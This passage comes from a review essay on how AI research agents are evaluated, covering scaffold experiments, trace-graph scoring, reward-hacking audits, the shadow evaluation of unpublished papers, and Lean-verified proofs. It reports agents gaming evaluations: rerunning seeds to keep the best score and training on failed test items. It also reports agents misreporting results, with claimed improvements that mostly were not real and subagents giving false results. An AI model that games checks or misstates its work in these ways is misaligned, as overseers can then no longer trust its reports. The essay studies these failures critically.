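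The researchers had also switched off some of the tool's filters in these runs, because models without access to their history kept applying the same ones. Part of the change may therefore have occurred because the models had fewer ways to narrow the search. The extra exploration did not measurably improve the results overall. Searching near known successes works well on some problems, so an auditor who finds that an agent explored little still has to ask whether exploration was useful for that problem.

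### Scaffolds that ask for criticism, tests or alternatives

In these chemistry tasks, the researchers supplied the list of options. Klahr and Dunbar's participants sometimes had to find a hypothesis that wasn't on any list, and Schunn and Klahr added that discoverers may need a new way of representing the problem. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a problem of this kind.

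The experiment uses a simulated world with five areas, each with its own objects and instruments. An introductory lesson teaches the agent that every visible object is a separate individual that works at its own rate. This is true of the examples in the lesson but not in general. Several objects, even in different areas, can belong to one hidden individual that acts through only one of them at a time. It is as if a hatchery had dozens of taps but only a few pumps, and each pump could supply only one tap at a time. Someone who assumed that every tap had its own pump could explain each dry tap separately and never discover that the taps share pumps.

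The agent can take up to 200 actions to investigate. It must also predict three instrument readings that will follow a change it has never seen. A scripted route collects the readings needed for the prediction in 39 actions, so 200 is enough in principle. Li and colleagues scored how many of 18 possible findings the agent had both obtained evidence for and stated in its notes.

The researchers varied whether they described the general form of the hidden structure to the agent, and whether they put related records side by side or left them scattered. Eleven models worked in a simple scaffold that kept their records but didn't direct the inquiry. Without the description, the models rejected the assumption they had been taught, on average, in 46% of runs, but none proposed the hidden property that makes several objects one individual. When the records were scattered, the description raised interventions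 per run from 5.0 to 14.8 but added only about one finding. Putting related records side by side added about half a finding.

Li and colleagues then tried three more directive scaffolds on five of the models, without describing the hidden structure.

| Scaffold | What it adds | Extra findings, out of 18 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-critique | Periodically rewrites the best current account, open puzzles and contradicted beliefs | 0.23 | −0.08 to 0.55 |
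| Falsification | Keeps rival accounts with their predictions, and screens tests by which accounts they could refute | 0.26 | −0.03 to 0.56 |
| Evolution | Varies a set of candidate mechanisms and keeps those that best fit past events | 0.18 | −0.10 to 0.50 |

All three intervals include zero, so the scaffolds may have had no effect on discovery. Falsification and evolution made about twenty times as many extra model calls as self-critique, for about the same gain.

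Falsification changed how the agents investigated. The number of runs in which an agent made no intervention fell from 18 of 39 to 5 of 39. An auditor who graded the process by counting tests would have recorded a large improvement, although the agents discovered hardly anything more. More tests had not always helped Wason's students either, and here none of the explanations the agents were testing was the right one.

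Two newer systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 7.6 and 7.1 findings, each in its developer's own scaffold. The other eleven models averaged 3.5 on the same versions of the world. This does not show that the scaffolds alone caused the gap, because the models differed too. Claude Opus 5 averaged between 6.2 and 7.1 findings in the simple scaffold, depending on the help it received, though on a larger set of versions. No system predicted all three readings correctly within 200 actions. Given 600 actions and both kinds of help, Claude Fable 5.1 did so once.

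### What the artificial settings leave out

The proportions in these experiments depend on the researchers' design as well as on the agents. Zhang and colleagues gave equal weight to six conditions, and the search tool failed at some point in five of them. If a real tool fails once in a thousand searches, continuing to try is a much better policy than their averages suggest. They also chose the threshold of five useless results for sources that recover after at most three failures. When they let a source recover later, the enforced rule could make the agent give up just before the source recovered. Using such a rule on a real archive therefore requires first finding out how that archive fails.

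Artificial tasks also remove knowledge that a researcher would normally use. Luo and colleagues needed a task with no history, because otherwise a system might have picked a dataset just because it was well known. But in an established field, a dataset's reputation can be a good reason to choose it. Agent Laboratory tended to take the first four names on a list of meaningless codes, but it may not do the same with names it recognizes.

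Scoring an agent's conduct in these settings requires knowing beforehand which paragraph is useful, which label is wrong or which law governs the world, and nobody working on an open problem knows this. Li and colleagues haven't yet had people explore their world, so it is unclear whether a good scientist with 200 actions would discover the hidden individuals either. An agent that works for days on a question it chose itself can also make mistakes that these experiments gave it no chance to make, such as misunderstanding what its client wanted to know.

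## Scoring the recorded runs of AI research agents

Even when an agent works on an open problem, a reader can check its trace to see whether it used the results it collected, tested the explanations it proposed, and revised or dropped them when a test contradicted them. Traces can run to hundreds of steps, so several groups have tried to automate this reading and reduce each trace to a few numbers.

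### Turning a trace into a graph

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues ran research agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. In four domains, including molecular simulation and atomic force microscopy, the agent mostly has to carry out a known procedure. In three others, it has to work out something hidden: the structure of a molecule from its spectra, the ions in a solution, or the layout of a resistor network from measurements between its nodes. The eighth, planning how to synthesize a molecule, falls in between.

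The agents used three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B) in two simple scaffolds. In one scaffold, ReAct, the model writes out its thoughts alongside its tool calls. The researchers studied the agents' reasoning in a sample of 626 ReAct traces.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 read these traces in two passes. In the first, it labelled passages as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments or commitments, and quoted the text that supported each label. In the second, it linked the passages to show, for example, that a test yielded evidence, or that evidence informed a judgment or contradicted a hypothesis. An update links an old hypothesis to its revision. In the resulting graph, each good or bad habit has a recognizable pattern of links. For example, a hypothesis is untested if it isn't linked to any test, and evidence is unused if no later thought is linked to it.

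| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| At least one piece of evidence left unused | 68% |
| At least one hypothesis left untested | 53% |
| No belief update anywhere in the trace | 71% |
| A belief revised after a refutation | 26% |
| Several independent tests converging on one hypothesis | 7% |

Some of the traces behind these figures are hard to defend. One agent asked for possible structures for a molecule and received a list of twenty, including the right one. It then guessed structures one at a time without going back to the list. Another proposed a structure, simulated its spectrum, and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had three. It wrote that the compound couldn't be of that type, but submitted the structure anyway, on the grounds that simulations can be wrong.

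*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* describes a similar lack of revision. An agent that simply planned and iterated spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs. In both studies, the researchers could count only the updates that the agents wrote down.

### Why so much evidence went unused

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that current agents carry out scientific workflows without reasoning scientifically. Their most striking figure, the rate of unused evidence, is also the hardest to interpret. Agents left evidence unused in 82% of traces from procedural tasks, 66% from synthesis planning, and 60% from tasks with something hidden. Yet they did best on the procedural tasks, and the leading set-ups almost always completed some of these. If leaving evidence unused were a serious fault, one would expect it to be least common in the tasks agents did best on.

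The labelling rule is probably part of the explanation, because it treats every reply from a tool as evidence. If an agent saves a file and moves on without using the tool's confirmation, it has left a piece of evidence unused. Procedural tasks involve many such replies. A trace is also counted as showing the pattern if it occurs even once. If an agent uses 95% of the replies it receives, the chance that it leaves at least one unused in a trace with 20 replies is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

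The instructions for the labelling model may have raised the figure further. The model had to omit uncertain links, which prevents it from inventing links but makes more evidence look unused. It also read the traces in windows of 20 messages, so it may have missed links between passages further apart.

Three experts checked the labels in 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of them. The experts agreed with each other 92.6% of the time, but they accepted nearly every label, and two experts who each rejected 4% of labels at random would agree about 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.067. Ríos-García and colleagues prefer an adjusted measure, which gives 0.853, because kappa is known to be low when one answer is so common. The labels may well be accurate, but the experts seldom rejected the same ones. Checking the links a model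 has made is also a poor way to find the ones it missed.

Comparing the three models gives another reason to treat the patterns separately.

| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence left unused | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| No belief update | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revision after refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several tests converging | 13% | 2% | 6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best in most domains, and it left evidence unused most often but also revised its beliefs most often. GPT-OSS-120B did worst in the ReAct scaffold and left the least evidence unused. Three models are too few to establish a correlation, and GPT-OSS-120B often produced malformed responses, so it may have had less evidence to ignore. Still, revision looks like the better sign of a capable agent. (The appendix's text gives much lower rates of revision after refutation, 4% for Claude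 Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o. The table's figures fit the overall rate of 26% far better.)

Some of the 71% of traces without an update may come from agents that had nothing to revise, because their first hypothesis was right or a standard procedure worked. To judge whether agents are stubborn, we need to know how often they kept a belief after something had contradicted it.

### Giving agents part of an earlier run

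Ríos-García and colleagues also tested whether better context would help. They chose tasks that agents solved between 20% and 80% of the time. Each new run started with part of the trace from an earlier successful or failed run, presented as the new agent's own history. The agent received either the first one or two steps of that trace or all but the last one or two, and the scaffold repeated the tool calls so that their results were current.

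Agents building a machine-learning pipeline succeeded more often when given just one or two steps from a successful run. Agents identifying a molecule or ions, or planning a synthesis, improved only if they received nearly all of a successful run. Receiving nearly all of a failed run cut the success rate on the identification tasks to 12% or less, but agents building a pipeline still succeeded at least 40% of the time.

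According to the paper's abstract, the faulty reasoning patterns persist even when agents receive nearly complete successful runs. But the experiment measured success, which rose in that condition, and did not measure how often the patterns occurred. The early steps of the successful runs may also have contained little that the agents lacked. An agent identifying a molecule will ask for a spectrum whether or not an earlier agent did. The failed runs are more informative, since agents that started from a mistaken line of reasoning seldom recovered from it.

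The paper's other main conclusion is that these habits come from the base model and that changing the scaffold won't fix them. In a statistical model of the agents' success, the scaffold accounts for 1.5% of the explained variance. The abstract attributes 41.4% to the base model, but the results section attributes that same share to reasoning ability, which the researchers estimated from separate test questions. The appendix attributes 45.2% to the model's identity, meaning its knowledge and reasoning together. These attributions are inconsistent, but each figure is far larger than the scaffold's share.

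However, a small average share can hide a large effect on one language model. With ReAct, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0 on both surface construction and the machine-learning task. With the other scaffold, which passes tool calls through a separate interface, it scored 1.00 and 0.80. Its trouble with ReAct's format is a likely reason for the gap. None of the eight statistical models the researchers compared lets the scaffold's effect vary by language model, so the 1.5% can't reflect a difference like this.

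Both scaffolds were also deliberately simple, with no separate planning stage and no second agent to criticize the first. Li and colleagues' falsification scaffold did change how often agents ran tests, although it didn't clearly lead to more discoveries. Two simple scaffolds are not enough to establish Ríos-García and colleagues' claim that better reasoning has to come from training, though they may be right. Newer models have replaced all three that they tested, and the version of GPT-4o they used dated from August 2024.

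### Opportunities taken and opportunities offered

Counting the traces that contain a revision can't distinguish a stubborn agent from one that never met a contradiction. Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, address this by counting only the occasions that called for a particular response:

score = opportunities taken / opportunities offered.

If no result ever contradicts an agent's ideas, the agent gets no score for revision, and not a zero.

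Their method also begins by turning the trace into a graph with two kinds of node. Propositions are what the agent states, such as beliefs, predictions, questions, and assumptions it relies on. Acts are what it does, such as gathering information, checking a prediction, or changing earlier work. A language model extracts both kinds and must quote the trace exactly for each node. A program discards any node whose quotation doesn't occur in the step it cites. For questions that span several steps, such as whether a check bears on a particular prediction, the method takes the majority of three answers from the language model. The program then assembles the graph and does the counting.

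Only the result of an executed action can count as evidence for or against a proposition, so an agent gains nothing by describing experiments it never ran. It also gets no credit for predicting a surprise if the prediction first appears in the trace after the surprise. Shi and colleagues intended these safeguards for agents that know how they will be scored, but applied the method only to agents that didn't know.

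| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Whether stated beliefs rest on results already in the trace, claim no more than those results support, and hold up when tested, and whether the agent tests its assumptions |
| Experiment | Whether checks change the standing of a stated proposition, and whether the agent reads and judges the results of its experiments |
| Revision | Whether the agent repairs an idea that a result has contradicted, or explains why it failed |
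| No reward hacking | Whether the agent avoids manipulating the evaluation |

The first three scores are averages of one or more shares. In a published example, an agent made 59 checks, and 33 of them changed the standing of something it had stated. It also launched 62 experiments, and it read and judged the results of 30 without later withdrawing its verdict. Its experiment score is the average of 33/59 (0.56) and 30/62 (0.48), which is 0.52. Results also contradicted three of its ideas, and it dealt with all three. That would give it 1.00 for revision, but Shi and colleagues require at least five opportunities, so it gets no revision score.

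The score for reward hacking is 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of separate instances of manipulation. One instance halves the score no matter how long the run is. If the score were the share of honest acts, an agent could cheat once in a thousand steps and lose almost nothing.

The experiment score can penalize careful inquirers for repeating a test. A check counts if it is the first to support or contradict a proposition, or if it reverses an earlier result. Ruth's earlier run gave five results: copper, virus, copper, copper, copper. The first counts because it is new, and the second and third count because each reverses the one before. The last two only repeat what she has already found, so they are scored as missed opportunities and her share is 3/5. Yet those two results raised her credence in copper from 0.80 to 0.985, and Wald's method would have required them. Ríos-García and colleagues,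 by contrast, treat several tests converging on one hypothesis as a mark of good reasoning, so the two groups would grade some of the same conduct in opposite ways.

### What 119 runs contained

Shi and colleagues applied the method to 119 existing runs on 12 tasks. In 91 of them, an agent had ten hours to train a small language model to do well on one of six tests. In 20, agents improved the design of a computer chip component, and a hidden grader scored their designs. In the other eight, agents tried to beat a record in the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a language model quickly.

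For the chip designs and the speedrun, the benchmarks logged the real result of each experiment, so the researchers could compare it with the agent's verdict. A result counted as a real improvement if it beat the best earlier result in that run.

| Agent's verdict | Really improved: speedrun | Really improved: chip design | Built on later: speedrun | Built on later: chip design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
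| Improvement | 16% | 29% | 91% | 52% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| None stated | 3% | 31% | 33% | 51% |

Only 16% of the improvements agents claimed on the speedrun were real, and only 29% of those they claimed on chip design were. The speedrun agents' verdicts were still somewhat informative, since a claimed improvement was much more likely to be real than any other result. On chip design, a claimed improvement was no more likely to be real than a result the agent hadn't judged.

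The speedrun agents mainly had trouble with noise. Results differed more between two runs of the same configuration than they did after most changes to it. An agent that tries many changes and keeps those that look best will therefore collect lucky results, much as investigators who stop a clinical trial at a favourable moment tend to overestimate the treatment. The agent then builds on those results, and 194 of 324 follow-up experiments (60%) extended a win that wasn't real. Some of the agents' judgements may be less mistaken than they appear, because an agent might correctly call a change an improvement on the version it started from even though it didn't beat the best in the run.

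Shi and colleagues then looked for statistics of the agents' actions that correlated with better results. The number of steps in a run was almost unrelated to its rank on the task, with a correlation of +0.03. The number of ideas that the agent first tested in the second half of the run correlated with rank at +0.53. On 9 of 10 tasks, the best run included more such ideas than the worst.

The reason may be that repeated tries of an idea bring smaller gains. In the chip design logs, agents spent 36% of their experiments on the fourth or later try of an idea. These tries succeeded about as often as earlier ones but produced only 10% of the total gain. On the speedrun, first tries produced 72% of the gain.

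Of the statistics Shi and colleagues examined, the number of new ideas tested late in a run separated good runs from bad ones most strongly. They are open about choosing it after seeing the results, but the strongest of several correlations usually looks stronger than it is. Better models might also have more ideas while getting better results for other reasons. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing pairs of runs in which the same model attempted the same task twice. The run with the higher score tested more late ideas in 11 of 16 pairs, but a split at least that favourable would occur about one time in ten if there were no connection. Dividing the count by the number of steps also lowered the correlation from 0.53 to 0.36. The finding is plausible, but it needs a test on new runs.

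No agent working on a chip design used all its time, and the median run stopped after 19% of it. On all five chip tasks, the best run stopped later than the worst. If the remaining time was free, stopping early is hard to reconcile with Good's theorem about free evidence. The agents that Zhang and colleagues studied instead searched for too long.

### Checking the scorer

Outside auditors had already checked 90 of the 91 runs in which agents trained a language model, to see whether the agent had put test items into its training data or used a forbidden model. They found 11 cases of cheating. The reward-hacking score flagged 10 of these and missed the other because the record didn't include the script that built the training data.

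The score also flagged 12 or 13 runs in which the auditors had found no cheating, for a total of 23. These may not be false alarms, because the score covers more kinds of manipulation than the auditors' ruling. In 3 of the 4 instances by GPT models, for example, the agent reran one recipe with different random seeds and kept the best-scoring result. Luo and colleagues provoked the same fault by reversing test scores, but these agents committed it without being provoked. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 usually used a cruder method, looking up which test items they had failed and writing training examples to cover them.

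The audit supports only the reward-hacking score. Shi and colleagues checked whether the scores for evidence, experiment and revision stay the same when the scoring is repeated. Across all the scores, the median difference was 0.04 when the same language model scored a record twice and 0.08 when another model scored it, but the averages for each score are less reassuring.

| Average difference between | Evidence | Experiment | Revision |
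|---|---|---|---|
| Two scorings by the same judge | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Scorings by two different judges | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Two different agent models | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Changing the judge altered the evidence score about as much as changing the agent did. This comparison is rough, because the two judges scored at most 12 chip-design records, only two of which had revision scores. Still, the models' evidence scores range only from 0.65 to 0.78, so it would be rash to rank the models by them, and the experiment score is more reliable.

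Even the experiment score has a blind spot, because it depends on the agent writing down what it is testing. Claude Opus 5 had the highest evidence score of the six models, at 0.78, and by far the lowest experiment score, at 0.08. The likely reason is that its records leave out most of its reasoning. Its experiments then seem to bear on nothing, and each one counts as a missed opportunity. Evidence and revision get their opportunities from the written account, so a terse agent simply has fewer of them. In Claude Opus 5's case, there were too few to give it any revision score. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish reasoning that an agent didn't write down from reasoning that never happened. (Whether written reasoning reflects what really drives an agent is a further problem.)

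The same gap affects a comparison of research styles. Shi and colleagues profile six habits without judging them good or bad, such as whether an agent states a hypothesis before the first experiment that tests it. GPT-5.5 did so for 43% of its propositions and Claude Opus 5 for 2%. This difference resembles Klahr and Dunbar's distinction between theorists and experimenters, but Claude Opus 5 might be a theorist whose theories don't appear in the record.

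### Counting errors

*OpenDiscoveryTrace* (Bansal and Balaji, 2026) records an agent's work in a fixed format as it happens. Each step has nine fields, including the agent's thought, its action, the result, any error, what prompted any change of strategy, and the agent's stated confidence. Of the 558 traces, 372 come from three leading models that each attempted the same 124 tasks in drug discovery, materials science, genomics and scientific literature.

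A language model judged whether the answers were right. The three models' success rates were too close to separate them, but their error counts were very different.

| | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 88.6% | 89.3% | 83.9% |
| Errors per trace | 0.08 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Strategy changes per trace | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

An outcome score would therefore miss a roughly thirtyfold difference in errors between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. That difference may not matter to the quality of the inquiry. The errors in this table are mostly failed tool calls, and an agent that writes code, sees it crash and repairs it may be working sensibly. Claude Opus 4.6 used Python for 98% of its tool calls, so its code had many chances to crash. The failures would matter more if each one took up a day of laboratory work.

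Bansal and Balaji also classify errors by type, and find that most of Claude Opus 4.6's errors were misuses of tools, while most of GPT-5.4's were errors of reasoning. But they detect reasoning errors by searching for phrases such as "let me correct", so they count mistakes that an agent notices and mentions but miss those it never notices. Ríos-García and colleagues would count many of the same corrections as good reasoning.

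Their overall process score has a similar problem. It averages four components, including how few steps and how few errors a run contains. Daniel took one step and made no errors that a scaffold could detect, so he would score very well on both.

The traces are also short. Half of those from the leading models have two steps or fewer, so they show very little about how an agent revises its views over a long inquiry. Many tasks are simple look-ups, such as the molecular weight of aspirin. In most runs, the web search was simulated, with the model answering from its own knowledge.

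### Do process scores predict results?

If a process score measures good inquiry, agents with higher scores should be right more often over many runs. We would have reason to doubt either the score or the standard behind it if high and low scorers were right equally often over hundreds of varied problems.

Bansal and Balaji used several statistical methods to predict success directly from the number of steps, tool calls, errors and revisions in a run's trace, along with a few similar features. They scored each method by the probability that it would rank a random successful run above a random failed one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The methods scored between 0.37 and 0.50, so none did better than guessing.

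This is only weak evidence against process scores in general. Counts of steps and errors are a poor way to tell whether an agent tested its ideas, and most runs succeeded, which left few failures to learn from. The data are also odd, because Bansal and Balaji report a success rate of 87.3% but give the accuracy of always predicting success as 69.3%. These two figures should be equal.

Ríos-García and colleagues analysed reasoning patterns regardless of whether the answer was right. Their comparisons between models and domains gave mixed results, because better performance went with more revision but also with more unused evidence. They argue that the process still matters, because when an agent ignores evidence and gets the right answer anyway, nobody knows how reliable it will be on a new problem. That is a good reason to examine the process, but it is also a prediction, which researchers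 could test by checking whether agents with fewer faulty patterns do better on unfamiliar tasks.

Shi and colleagues' finding about new ideas that appear late in a run comes closest to a positive result, but it is based on the agents' actions and isn't one of the four competence scores. They left written reasoning out of their analysis of results because some records lack it, and they report no correlation between the competence scores and success. An agent's score for evidence or revision may usefully describe its conduct, but nobody has yet shown that it predicts whether the agent will be right.

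One way to get a closer connection is to build the result into the score. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) covers tasks in which a verifier grades the agent's work at each checkpoint. It uses these grades to calculate three process scores, for the agent's choice of direction, its execution, and its use of feedback. The scores are easy to reproduce because they don't rely on a language model as judge. But the direction score measures whether the chosen directions lead quickly to a strong solution, so it will tend to agree with the final result almost by definition. The method also requires a verifier, which the hatchery owner doesn't have.

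An independent test would need many runs. Suppose agents succeed on 70% of the runs in which they investigate soundly and on 60% of the rest. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 350 runs of each kind. If the scorer put a fifth of each kind in the wrong group, the apparent difference would shrink from ten percentage points to six, and they would need nearly 1,000 of each. Scoring a run by Shi and colleagues' method took a median of 652 calls to a language model, so scoring 2,000 runs would take roughly 1.3 million calls.

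## Case reports of AI agents on open-ended research

People who read a few runs closely can follow an early decision through to its consequences days later. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, read the logs of agents working on questions whose answers no program could check. By contrast, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model in October 2026, a computer had already checked the proofs in many of them. If a reader can confirm an answer without knowing how the agent found it, the reason for judging how the agent worked is less obvious.

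### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public, and gave each question to an agent. They then asked the researchers who had written the original papers to grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agents couldn't look up the findings, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

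One question was whether a language model's "personas", its stable patterns of behaviour, can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The other was how to build a detector for a kind of model that predicts from tables of data. The detector should raise an alarm when new data differ from the old in a way that makes the model less accurate, but not when the difference is harmless.

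Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw. It had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 of model use, credit for renting processors, and access to the web. It could check its remaining time and money at any time. It could get reviews of its drafts from three outside AI tools and from a subagent that saw only the finished paper. In pilot runs, agents had settled on an approach too early, so the researchers barred the agents from writing for the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough.

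The personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. It got some positive results from the first, ignored the other two, and stopped exploring after five hours. It had hoped to show that trained traits carry over to behaviour it hadn't trained, but it dropped that aim after one early test found nothing. It then used its compute to confirm the negative result on more models. Its reviewer gave the first draft 3 out of 10, and the agent ran the stronger experiments the reviewer demanded. It also tested a rival method with an equal training budget, which overturned its main claim. On the extra day, it spent nine hours testing a new method. The method failed, and the agent recorded the failure and finished.

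The detector agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours. It then argued that no such detector could exist and spent most of the remaining time on a paper reporting that negative result. Ten rounds of review and revision each ended in a "weak reject".

| | Personas | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Settled on an approach | After 5 hours, with 42 planned | About 40 hours earlier than planned |
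| Share of model budget used | Just over a third | About 41% |
| Agent's own last verdict | Below "weak accept" | "Weak reject" |
| Authors' rating, out of 6 | 2 | 1 |

### What went wrong in the search

Both agents began with their most ambitious idea. That order is defensible, since Weitzman's rule also favours opening a box early if it might hold a very large prize. But the rule assumes that opening a box reveals exactly what is in it, whereas the agents ran small tests, mostly on synthetic or hand-picked data, that could easily have missed a real effect. They discarded their ideas one by one, starting with the best, and were left with the least interesting.

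They also revised their beliefs too much in response to these tests. Suppose each of the detector agent's six approaches had an independent 30% chance of working, and its test would pass 30% of approaches that worked and 5% of those that didn't. A failed test should then lower the agent's credence in an approach from 0.30 to 0.24. After all six failed, the chance that at least one worked would still be 81%, down from 88% at the start. This doesn't count approaches the agent never thought of.

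Viet Nguyen, who graded the detector paper, called the step from a few failures to a general impossibility "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". He also wrote that, in his experience, the signals the agent had tried don't work. So the agent may have been right about every approach it rejected, but Nguyen still gave the paper the lowest possible rating, partly because the agent generalized from those failures.

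### Revised claims and unrevised plans

Across fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. It raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. For example, it pointed out that the personas agent had hand-picked its traits, and David Africa, who graded that paper, made the same complaint. But the serious objections appeared among many minor ones, and the agents responded to them all in much the same way, by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

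Adding a caveat can be a good revision because it brings a claim closer to what the evidence supports, and Nguyen praised the detector paper's honesty about its limitations. But a caveat doesn't answer the question. The agents had good reason to look for a new plan, and although they often reran experiments and added checks, neither started over. They could have given the problem to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed approaches, but they rarely did. The task may have contributed to this, because the agents had to submit a paper and had no option to report that they had found nothing worth publishing.

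Their conduct was better in other respects. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to make a result more attractive, unlike the systems that Luo and colleagues caught choosing results by their test scores. Subagents reported false results five times, and the main agent caught each one. The detector agent noticed that a replication seemed to reverse its negative finding, checked the statistics, and found an error. This was good practice, but the result it checked was unwelcome, and an agent that checks only unwelcome results will still drift towards its favourite conclusion. One incident can't show whether this agent checked welcome results as carefully.

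### Leaving money unspent

The agents finished with more than half of their model budgets left, although the researchers had encouraged them to spend the money. If the remaining budget was free to use, this looks like a plain violation of Good's theorem, as it did with the chip-design agents that stopped early. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work more slowly.

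However, the researchers expect that more time would only have produced a longer paper with the same central limitations. The extra day slightly supports this, since it led to one failed experiment and another "weak reject". If they are right, stopping was reasonable for an agent that was going to keep its plan. The mistake was to keep the plan, and to stop exploring so early that the agent had no better one.

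A repeat of the detector study shows that agents can also explore for too long. To check whether the OpenClaw scaffold was to blame for the earlier results, Kirgis and colleagues gave the same question and budgets to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, its developer's own scaffold. The agent again ran tests that were too small and made no new contribution. It did register its hypotheses, and it used a real dataset that had shifted, whereas the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. But it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It used most of the money to try different hypotheses and began testing one at scale only when little remained. Advice to explore for longer, which would have suited the Claude agents, would have made this agent do worse.

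### How far two cases can go

Kirgis and colleagues base their findings on five runs, two of which were pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa remarked in a side comment on his review that the agent's paper missed the point of his own, which suggests that it is hard for graders to set their own answers aside. The AI reviewers didn't have that difficulty, but their agreement with the graders adds little. Since both papers were poor, nobody can tell whether the agents' own reviewer recognized poor work or would have rejected any paper.

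Outcome bias may also have affected how the logs were read. Kapoor and Narayanan describe in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, spending over a hundred hours on the logs to understand why the papers had failed. People who read a log with that aim will probably find more faults than people who don't know how the run ended. The core team's members also disclose that they were known for doubting that AI will soon automate its own development. However, the results partly contradicted the researchers' expectations. Before the runs, most of the collaborators they surveyed predicted that an agent would get stuck in errors it couldn't fix and would report results selectively. The agents did all the engineering, and the log readers found no selective reporting.

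The study also lacks a human comparison. The original authors had months, and nobody gave a researcher six days and the same budget. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a person might have backtracked sooner. That is plausible, but some of Wason's students kept testing a rule after he had told them it was wrong.

The collaborators disagree about why the agents failed. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others blame "epistemic lock-in", meaning that the agents couldn't let go of an approach. Supplying ideas might help if the agents failed at searching for a better plan, but not if they failed at revision and would have kept the old one anyway. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving an agent a promising alternative halfway through a failing run. The logs alone can't separate them, but they do show that an agent can have an accurate list of its paper's main faults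 and still not change its approach.

### When a computer has checked the answer

Nguyen had to judge the detector agent's conclusion partly by how the agent reached it, because the reliability of its claim that nothing would work depended on the quality of its search. Some conclusions don't depend on a search in this way. Kepler's orbit of Mars is no less correct because of the twenty-two irrational hypotheses that Peirce complained about. One could therefore object to process evaluation on the grounds that how an inquirer reached an answer no longer matters once someone has independently verified it.

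OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts are a good test of the objection. They cover 372 families of results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI released many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

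Lean requires a theorem and its proof to be written in a formal language, and a core program called the kernel checks that the proof establishes the theorem. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains that a successful check shows that the proof proves the proposition as Lean has interpreted it, given the definitions and axioms in use. The result doesn't depend on whether the agent found the proof by insight, by copying or after many failed attempts.

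Post-hoc selection is also harmless here, though it does great damage to experiments. If a company tested 4,000 useless fish feeds at the 5% level and published only the successes, it would publish about 200 false results. If it attempts 4,000 theorems and publishes the ones with checked proofs, the failures don't weaken those proofs. So the objection is right about one question, whether the formal statement follows from the axioms.

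### Whether it is the right statement

Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript. One of OpenAI's manuscripts, HyperbolicObstruction, requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex, a shape built from points, edges and triangles. According to *LeanReviewBench* (2026), the Lean version omits the two-dimensional requirement, and OpenAI acknowledges this in its notes. Omitting a requirement can be harmless if the theorem is about every object of some kind, since a proof that every number has a property also covers the even numbers. But it can invalidate the result if the theorem is that some object exists, since a proof that some number has a property doesn't show that any even number does.

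Such mismatches are common even in careful work by people. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that people had formalized by hand and then reviewed. When the researchers had AI models check the statements, the models found mistakes in 11 of them. In another seven cases, the audit found that the published paper had omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which its theorem was false. These figures show that human review is weaker assurance than it sounds, though they don't give an error rate for OpenAI's statements, which came from a different process.

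A formal proof may also cover only part of a manuscript's claim. *Studying proof data with proof theory* mentions a preprint arguing that parts of OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, don't match their Lean versions. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) surveys the October release family by family. In its initial classification, the formal statement for one family covered only a symmetric special case, and the Lean files for another covered only supporting lemmas from four of the nine manuscripts. The survey warns that its entries don't imply the files compile.

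Still, Lean greatly reduces what a human reader has to do. *LeanReviewBench* describes a theorem about Brownian motion whose formal proof depends on 227 items, from which a tool for choosing what people should read selected 14. A reader who trusts that selection can check those 14 and leave the rest of the proof to the computer. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) also separates the question of whether a theorem has a proof from whether its Lean statement matches the paper's, and uses a language model only for the second question.

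### The unchecked manuscripts

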